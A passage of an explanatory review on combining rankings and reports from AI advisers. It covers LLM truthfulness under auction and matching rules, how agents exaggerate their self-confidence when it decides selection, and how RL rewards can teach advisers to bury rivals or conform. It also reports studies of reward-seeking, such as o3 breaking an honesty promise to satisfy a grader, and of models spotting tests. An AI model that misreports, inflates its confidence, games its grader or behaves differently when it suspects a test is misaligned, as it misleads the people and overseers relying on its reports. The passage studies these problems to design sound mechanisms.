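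Results under the Boston rule are good evidence that high rates of honesty in these markets don't merely reflect copying, even though honesty requires only copying a ranking from the prompt. Models misreported far more often under this rule, and in several positions the misreports usually won them a place at least as good as the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Some models therefore responded to a chance to gain. They were less competent under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, a variant that improves some applicants' places but gives up strategy-proofness, and many of their false rankings there left them worse off.

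Strategy-proofness didn't guarantee honest reports either. Under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule in which applicants in effect trade their priorities at different schools, Gemini 2.5 Flash was honest about 70–90% of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was also less honest when the prompt described a market for jobs instead of school places, although the incentives were identical. Hoshino and colleagues noticed that models sometimes named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, even though the prompt mentioned neither. Familiarity with the rules may explain some of the models' honesty, in which case an aggregator using a newly invented rule should expect less honesty.

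### The same auction, two models

The second-price auction is another well-known strategy-proof rule. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bid therefore affects whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, so bidding one's true value is always the best choice. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction 30 times with each of two small, older open models. In the role of the bidder with the highest value, 90, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 runs, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

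The researchers conclude that a rule's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the model behind an agent. That seems right, but the contrast between the models is smaller than it looks. The second-highest value in their example is 65, so if the other bidders were roughly honest, every bid from 75 to 100 would have won at the same price. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing by being imprecise, and the right model won the item in every run. The 30 runs with Llama 4 Scout also repeated essentially one problem, so they don't show that it would bid correctly in others. Llama 4 Scout had looked less truthful in an earlier version of the test because it numbered the steps of its reasoning and the researchers' program took the first number in its reply as the bid.

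### How the explanation of a rule changes reports

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, looked more closely at why models misreport when honesty is best. For their main tests, they deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. In second-price auctions with values up to $49, each model underbid by an average of between $0.50 and $5.30, whereas people usually overbid.

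The models' written plans suggest that many were using a strategy suited to a different type of auction. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o hardly seemed to respond to the payment rule, planning to do this in 66% of auctions where the winner paid the highest bid, 68% where it paid the second-highest and 60% where it paid the third-highest.

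Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers measured the average error in bids and, for deferred acceptance, the share of pairs that a submitted ranking put in the wrong order.

| Change to the prompt | Average error in bids | Wrong pairs in rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard description | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Two or three sentences on why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| The possible outcomes set out one by one | $1.29 | 1.7% |
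| Instruction to be averse to risk | $4.71 | about 19% |

For rankings, the short explanation of why honesty is safe was that a rejection only moves an applicant to its next choice and never eliminates it. By contrast, models bid worse when asked to think about what the other bidders would do. An aggregator that uses a strategy-proof rule should therefore give its advisers such an explanation, and probably shouldn't invite them to speculate about one another. A cautious persona can also distort an adviser's reports, even when caution doesn't affect which answer is best under the rule.

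Replacing one large decision with several simple ones helped too. In an ascending auction, a bidder only has to decide whether to stay in as the price rises. While the price is below the bidder's value, leaving earns nothing and staying can't lose money, so the bidder can see that staying is safe without reasoning about other bids. This format reduced the average underbid of the worst model, Gemma, from $5.30 to $0.30. The equivalent for rankings is to ask an applicant whether a particular school is its favourite among those left. Models answered such questions wrongly between 0% and 8% of the time, but these rates aren't comparable with errors in complete rankings.

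A model's explanation was of limited use for judging whether it had understood. When a plan named an amount, that amount predicted the bid almost perfectly. But the sentences on safety improved bids even though none of the 600 plans repeated their point. Asking models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43% but barely changed bids.

Newer models mostly avoided the problem. Under the standard description, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of only $0.03. However, Zhu and colleagues tried an accurate rewording that called the winner's payment a "price to win" set by the other bids, and Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of these plans, the model mistook the auction for one where winners pay their own bids, and correctly derived the best strategy for that auction. With three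 bidders, that strategy is to bid two-thirds of the value, so a model that valued the item at $30 would bid $20. The rewording did not affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

Even a capable model's false report under a strategy-proof rule may therefore be a mistake rather than an attempt to manipulate. Such mistakes can also be systematic, because copies of one model tend to misread a sentence in the same way.

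### When models rate their own contributions

In the four-drafts example, adviser 1 would have a conflict of interest if it had written draft A. Models often face this conflict because many systems ask each agent how confident it is in its own work, then use the most confident agents' contributions. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exaggerate their confidence when it determines who is selected. Each group had six agents, and a coordinator could use only two contributions. Four agents ran on small Qwen3 models and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

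Researchers fixed each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs. One version had no stakes, which shows how much the answers vary by chance. When the agent benefited from being selected, its stated confidence was 0.218 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that could move into the top two by exaggerating, 95.8% did so.

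Adding a quadratic score for accuracy reduced the average exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. The agents had the same incentive as Boutilier's weather forecaster, because a small exaggeration lowers this score only slightly but can change the decision.

Boutilier's remedy was to deduct whatever the adviser gains from the decision. Zhou and colleagues compared it with their own mechanism, which adds a penalty for displacing others. An agent that displaces a rival with a reported 70% chance of being useful loses 0.7 points, then gains 1 point if a check shows that its own contribution was useful. Displacing the rival is therefore worthwhile only if the agent's real chance is above 70%. In these tests, each agent could see the expected payoff of every possible report but still chose which one to submit.

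| Payment | Average distance from the agent's initial confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score only | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Score minus the benefit of selection | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| The same, with the charge for displacing others | 0.014 | 0.8% |

The agents responded to the corrected incentives almost as the theory predicts. With the quadratic score alone, seeing the payoffs may well have made matters worse, because it showed the agents exactly which exaggerations would raise their payoffs. Both remedies require the coordinator to know how much each agent gains from being selected, and to check some contributions, including ones it didn't use, against a correct answer. Such checks are possible when the task is to diagnose a database fault, but not when it is to choose the best draft of a letter.

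### Self-preference as bias or strategy

Zhou and colleagues' comparison uses the test for manipulation from the first section, which looks for a change in a report when it starts to count. Since the contribution and the evidence stayed the same, an agent's sincere but mistaken opinion of its own work can't explain the increase. The exaggeration was strategic, at least in the sense that it followed the stated payoffs. The agents may have treated the payoffs as an instruction about what to aim for, but the coordinator would be misled either way.

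The self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured looks different from strategic misreporting. Their models favoured their own answers although they gained nothing from placing well, and the effect shrank slightly when the models were shown who had written each answer. If the models had been trying to promote their own work, the names should have helped them. The results fit a sincere preference for familiar kinds of answer, perhaps because a model judges by the same standards it used when writing.

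Model judges on a panel could favour their own answers and also misreport to influence the result. An aggregator could measure the two effects separately by asking for each ranking twice, once when it decides nothing and once when the winner's answer will be used. If a model ranked its own answer one place too high in the first case and three places too high in the second, one place would be favouritism and the other two would be a response to the stakes. Zhou and colleagues' agents rated only themselves, so their results don't show whether models would also mark down a rival's good work, as the artists did in Balietti and colleagues' exhibition game.

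## Training advisers under an aggregation rule

The language models that researchers have tested as voters and advisers had not been trained under the rules they faced. A developer could train them with reinforcement learning, which involves having a model produce many reports, scoring each one, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring reports more likely. Whether an adviser learns to misreport to influence the combined ranking depends largely on what the developer scores.

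### Three rewards for one report

Suppose a developer trains adviser 1 on thousands of jobs like the manager's. In each job, adviser 1's real judgement is ABCD, its colleagues honestly report BACD and BADC, the assistant uses the Borda rule, and the manager sends the top draft. A is better than B in 60% of these jobs, and C is better than D in 60%. A and B are each better than C in 90% of the jobs, and each better than D in 90%.

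The developer could reward adoption, giving adviser 1 a point whenever the manager sends the draft that adviser 1 ranked first. The developer could instead reward the final result, giving a point whenever the manager sends the better of A and B. Or the developer could reward accuracy. A test reader would later rate all four drafts, and adviser 1 would get a point for each of the six pairs it put in the right order.

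| Adviser 1's report | Combined ranking | Adoption | Final result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (honest) | BACD | 0 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| ACDB (buries B) | ABCD | 1 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| BACD (joins the others) | BACD | 1 | 0.4 | 4.6 |

Rewarding adoption rewards adviser 1's original lie, but it rewards ranking B first just as much. Burying a rival works only when the vote is close, whereas joining the majority works on any panel whose opinion the adviser can predict. I therefore expect this reward to produce mostly advisers that join the majority, which is bad for a manager who needs to hear that the price in B is wrong. If the developer instead rewards the success of a particular draft, such as one its own company wrote, joining the others brings no reward and burying B is the better strategy.

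Rewarding advisers for the final result also favors the lie here, but only because A is usually better, so the lie helps the manager. If all three advisers judged A against B independently and each was right 70% of the time, A would be better in only 30% of the cases where adviser 1 favored A and the other two favored B. Burying B would then have an expected reward of 0.3, and honesty 0.7. Adviser 1 would have to be right more than about 84% of the time for its judgment to outweigh those of two colleagues who are right 70% of the time. An adviser that learns to lie under this reward may therefore deserve more weight than the rule gives it.

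That conclusion depends on the developer recording the right result. If the developer rewards adviser 1 for drafts that the manager sends without changes, adviser 1 gains by burying any draft that is better but looks worse at a glance.

In the table, only the accuracy reward makes honest reporting the adviser's best option. It requires evidence about every draft, not only the one the manager sends, because otherwise the adviser can steer the manager towards drafts that are easy to predict. It also deters conformity only weakly. An adviser who joins the others loses 0.2 points, but conforming could easily score higher than honesty if the test reader had seen the colleagues' rankings and drifted towards them.

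### Learning to misreport without meaning to

An adviser can learn to misreport without understanding the Borda rule, having a concept of the other advisers, or intending to deceive them. Suppose it happens to put its favourite's main rival last in 1% of its reports, and each round of training multiplies the odds of doing so by 1.05 because those reports earn more reward. After about 190 rounds, it will put the rival last 99% of the time.

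Training can strengthen a habit the developer never rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple policy and GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. A second trait didn't affect the reward but tended to accompany high quality, and it became more common during training. When the trait was made to accompany poor quality instead, it became rarer. If no sampled action displayed the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

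Something similar could happen to an adviser that both writes and ranks drafts. If its own drafts are usually the best, ranking them first will usually be accurate, so training that rewards only accuracy may still reinforce a general habit of favouring its own work.

A developer may be able to see such changes coming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions that combine how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how much extra reward it earns. For the average reward $R$, the prediction is

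$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R,$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains for parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

When one adviser's report can't change the combined ranking, every report it might give earns the same reward for the final result. The spread in the formula is then zero, so the adviser learns nothing from that job. On a panel of hundreds, an adviser rewarded for the final result would learn very little about either honesty or manipulation. An adviser rewarded for adoption would keep learning to join the majority, however large the panel, because its reward depends on which draft it names.

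Experiments suggest that language models often learn to exploit loopholes in their training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games that each contained a flaw, which the models often learned to exploit without being told to. One game involved self-evaluation, which resembles a panel whose judges are also contestants. None of the games tested a rule for combining several advisers' reports.

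### Advisers that aim at the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score through actions its designers didn't intend. In a well-known example, a boat in a video game spun in circles collecting points, though it had no concept of reward. A reward-seeker reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. It may behave as intended if it expects a grader to catch any cheating.

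An aggregator can try to detect manipulation by changing its rule and checking whether the advisers' rankings change. This test could expose a reward-seeker that understands the new rule, but it would miss an adviser that training has left with a habit of burying rivals.

There is some evidence that training produces reward-seekers. A model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs that the grader and the developers wanted different things. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second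 copy on the reverse. If the copies then behaved differently, the difference showed whose preferences the model followed.

The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
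|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 later. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

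This is good evidence that a model can come to rely on its beliefs about what will score well, which an adviser would need to do to exploit a rule deliberately. It is weaker evidence about panels, because the tests involved one model at a time, mostly writing code, with no combined result. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. If a developer rewarded an adviser when its advice was adopted, the aggregator would in effect be the grader, and their findings would apply fairly directly. It is unclear whether an adviser trained on other tasks would try to please an aggregator.

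The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. This result is hard to reconcile with Meinke's statement that models now become reward-seekers "pretty convergently". One guess is that Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce the effect.

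*Physics of RL* gives a reason why the breadth of training might matter. In its toy model, reward-seeking competes with skills that work without thinking about reward. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can carry over to new tasks where a trick learned for one task may be useless. In simulations, sufficiently varied training made reward-seeking dominant even when it was rare at first. The result assumes that thinking about reward improves performance on average and carries over at least as well as other skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a reward-seeker do that task, which the post calls probably unrealistic.

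A designer worried about adviser 1's trick might train advisers under a random mixture of Borda, Kemeny and plurality, so that no single lie works reliably. If the toy model is right, this could backfire by favouring advisers that first work out which rule is in use.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. It has no direct findings about panels, but a developer could use the same approach to track how often an adviser buries rivals during training and how much of any increase comes from the adoption reward.

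### Copies of one model

A single round of training changes every copy of a model, so the copies can start misreporting together without having to agree to it, as people would. Such joint misreporting weakens peer prediction in particular.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, two honest readers earned 0.3 on average in the earlier example, and two advisers who judged only by length earned 0.5. Now suppose a model judges by length on a share $\lambda$ of drafts and reads the rest properly. Its copies do the same on the same drafts. If a share $c$ of the colleagues used to score it are copies and the rest are honest, independent readers, its expected score is

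$$0.3 + \lambda(0.5c - 0.3).$$

A person who started judging by length while everyone else read honestly would have $c = 0$ and would lose points. But a model whose copies make up more than 60% of its scorers gains from the first step toward doing so, and keeps gaining until it stops reading altogether. Honesty is an equilibrium, but that doesn't prevent this, because the copies all change at once.

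Scoring each model only against models from other developers makes $c$ zero, which solves the problem if those models don't also favor long drafts. Kohli found correlated errors even across model families, so some shared biases would probably remain.

Strategy-proof rules have a similar weakness. Copies that share a true ranking can't gain by all submitting the same false one, but copies with different information may hold different rankings, so this result doesn't cover them. If the developer trains them on their combined reward, training can find lies that benefit the group, even if the copies don't trust one another.

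### Cutting the reward's link to the result

A developer can choose what a model's training rewards, which is more control than a manager has over what a salesperson wants. The simplest protection against misreporting is to make sure that no adviser's reward depends on the combined ranking.

In the set-up that Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan study, each copy of a model earns a reward only for its own output, so none can gain by influencing the merged result. A designer who wants a balanced list of references can ask one copy for papers on one topic and a second copy for papers on another, then combine the lists. They prove that merging can help only if it does at least one of these things:

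- produces an output that no copy could have produced;
- covers more characteristics than the copies' separate outputs do;
- moves away from a limit that the copies' outputs had reached.

Separate rewards can therefore be worthwhile even when manipulation isn't a concern. But the designer has to know what to ask of each copy, and a manager who wants "a good one" hasn't specified that.

Some developers will be reluctant to stop rewarding adoption, since a company that sells advice earns more when customers follow it. They could mix in jobs with known answers and reward accuracy there. Let $f$ be the share of such jobs, and put accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example with four drafts, burying B gains a full point in an ordinary job and loses $1.6/6$, or about 0.27, in a job with a known answer. It therefore pays whenever

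$$1-f > 0.27f,$$

which means whenever fewer than about 79% of jobs have known answers. Joining the majority loses only 0.03 in those jobs, so it pays until their share reaches about 97%. If only 10% of jobs have known answers, the developer would have to multiply the accuracy reward by 34 to deter burying and by 270 to deter joining. Removing the adoption reward is much cheaper.

Jobs with known answers can also test an adviser after training, but only if it can't tell them from real ones. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognising a set-up as a test. In one, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the users as a test of its loyalties, and wrote code in the users' preferred style. An adviser like that could rank honestly whenever a job looked artificial. Old jobs whose outcomes the assistant has since learned would make better tests than invented ones, provided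 the model didn't see them in training.

All these measures assume that the aggregator's designer also trains the advisers. The designer of an assistant that consults models from several companies can't choose the rewards those models were trained on, and may not know what they were.

### Payment schemes tried on language models

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies peer prediction without retraining any model. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, judge the answers and are scored against one another. The paper proves that honest reporting is a dominant strategy for each discriminator, meaning it is best whatever the others do. It also proves that the agents converge on an honest equilibrium as they adjust their strategies over repeated rounds. The method improved factual accuracy on several benchmarks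 and performed competitively with much larger models.

Those results cover only factual questions, where researchers can check whether agreement led to the truth. The usual limits of peer prediction also apply. A discriminator may benefit if a particular answer wins, and honest discriminators may make the same mistake.

Wagering requires an outcome but not agreement. Luo and colleagues designed a scheme in which each model's wager becomes its weight, partly to fix two problems with an older scheme for human forecasters. In the older scheme, a forecaster's best strategy is to wager either nothing or the maximum, so wagers give little information about differences in expected performance. Its guarantee of honesty can also fail if forecasters change their minds after seeing one another's reports. In the new scheme, a model's best strategy is still to report its honest prediction, regardless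 of any information it has received from the others.

The researchers trained a small network for each model to choose wagers based on the model's internal activity. They tested groups of identical models with different private information, groups of different models, and groups that differed in both ways. The questions came from four question-answering benchmarks, including two medical ones, and a forecasting benchmark. The networks learned to wager more where their model had an advantage. This is the best evidence here that models can learn, under a reward tied to accuracy, to claim influence in proportion to what they know.

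The guarantee assumes that each model maximises its average payment on each question separately. None of the test groups included a model with an outside stake in the answer. Copies can get too much weight here too. If eight copies and one independent model are equally accurate and have the same expected advantage, they all wager the same amount, so the copies get eight-ninths of the weight even if they contribute only one opinion between them.

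Using a single language model to read the advice, make the decision, later judge whether it worked, and assign the rewards would give reports the influence over their own scoring that Della Penna warns against. Suppose a company wants to move its software to a new system and asks several providers for plans. If the same model chooses a plan because it is persuasively written and later judges whether the migration succeeded, the persuasive writing may be rewarded twice, and training on those rewards would make advisers more persuasive.

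The proposed remedy is to keep separate records for making decisions and for paying providers. Every report can influence the decision, but payment must be based on other evidence, such as hidden tests or a later audit. Della Penna divides the possible damage from influence over the evaluator equally between two causes. An adviser can change the evaluator's answer, or it can give a biased evaluator a report that fits the evaluator's existing bias. Removing the adviser's influence wouldn't make the evaluator accurate.

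Random audits can make a payment scheme work when it otherwise would not. In the earlier example, no payment worked once a report could shift the scoring answer's probabilities by 0.3 or more. If the shift is 0.4, but the assistant uses an independent answer for scoring in a randomly chosen half of cases, the average shift falls to 0.2. Paying more than $150 a point would then deter a lie worth $30.

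Della Penna argues that testing the system from outside can't establish that an adviser's influence is small, because a rich evaluation has too many possible answers to check. The designer has to build in a limit on influence, for instance by adding enough randomness that no single report can change the evaluation much. The paper has no experiments and leaves collusion and correlated advisers as open problems.

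### When the advisers are human raters

When people's comparisons train a model, one rater can sometimes change the model's behaviour by exaggerating. Suppose three raters each compare formal and casual answers ten times. Two of them pick the formal answer four times each, and the third picks it six times. Formal answers win 14 of the 30 comparisons, so the model learns to be casual. If the third rater always picks the formal answer, formal answers win 18 comparisons and the model learns to be formal.

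The developer could prevent this by estimating each rater's preference separately and using the median. The median rater picks formal answers 40% of the time whether or not the third rater exaggerates. But this method can fail when answers differ in more than one respect. Suppose the developer estimates how much each rater values brevity and warmth, then uses the median of each to choose between a brief, cold style and a long, warm one.

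| Rater | Value of brevity | Value of warmth | Preferred style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Brief |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Warm |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Brief |
| **Median** | **4** | **5** | **Warm** |

If rater 1 answers as though brevity were worth 7, the median for brevity rises to 6 and the brief style wins. The lie moves the median further from rater 1's true value for brevity, but rater 1 cares about the style of the answers rather than the median, and gets the style they prefer. In this case the majority also gets the style it prefers, because taking the medians separately had overruled two of the three raters. A direct majority vote between the two styles would have chosen the brief one and given nobody a reason to lie, but training usually involves choosing among far more than two ways of behaving.
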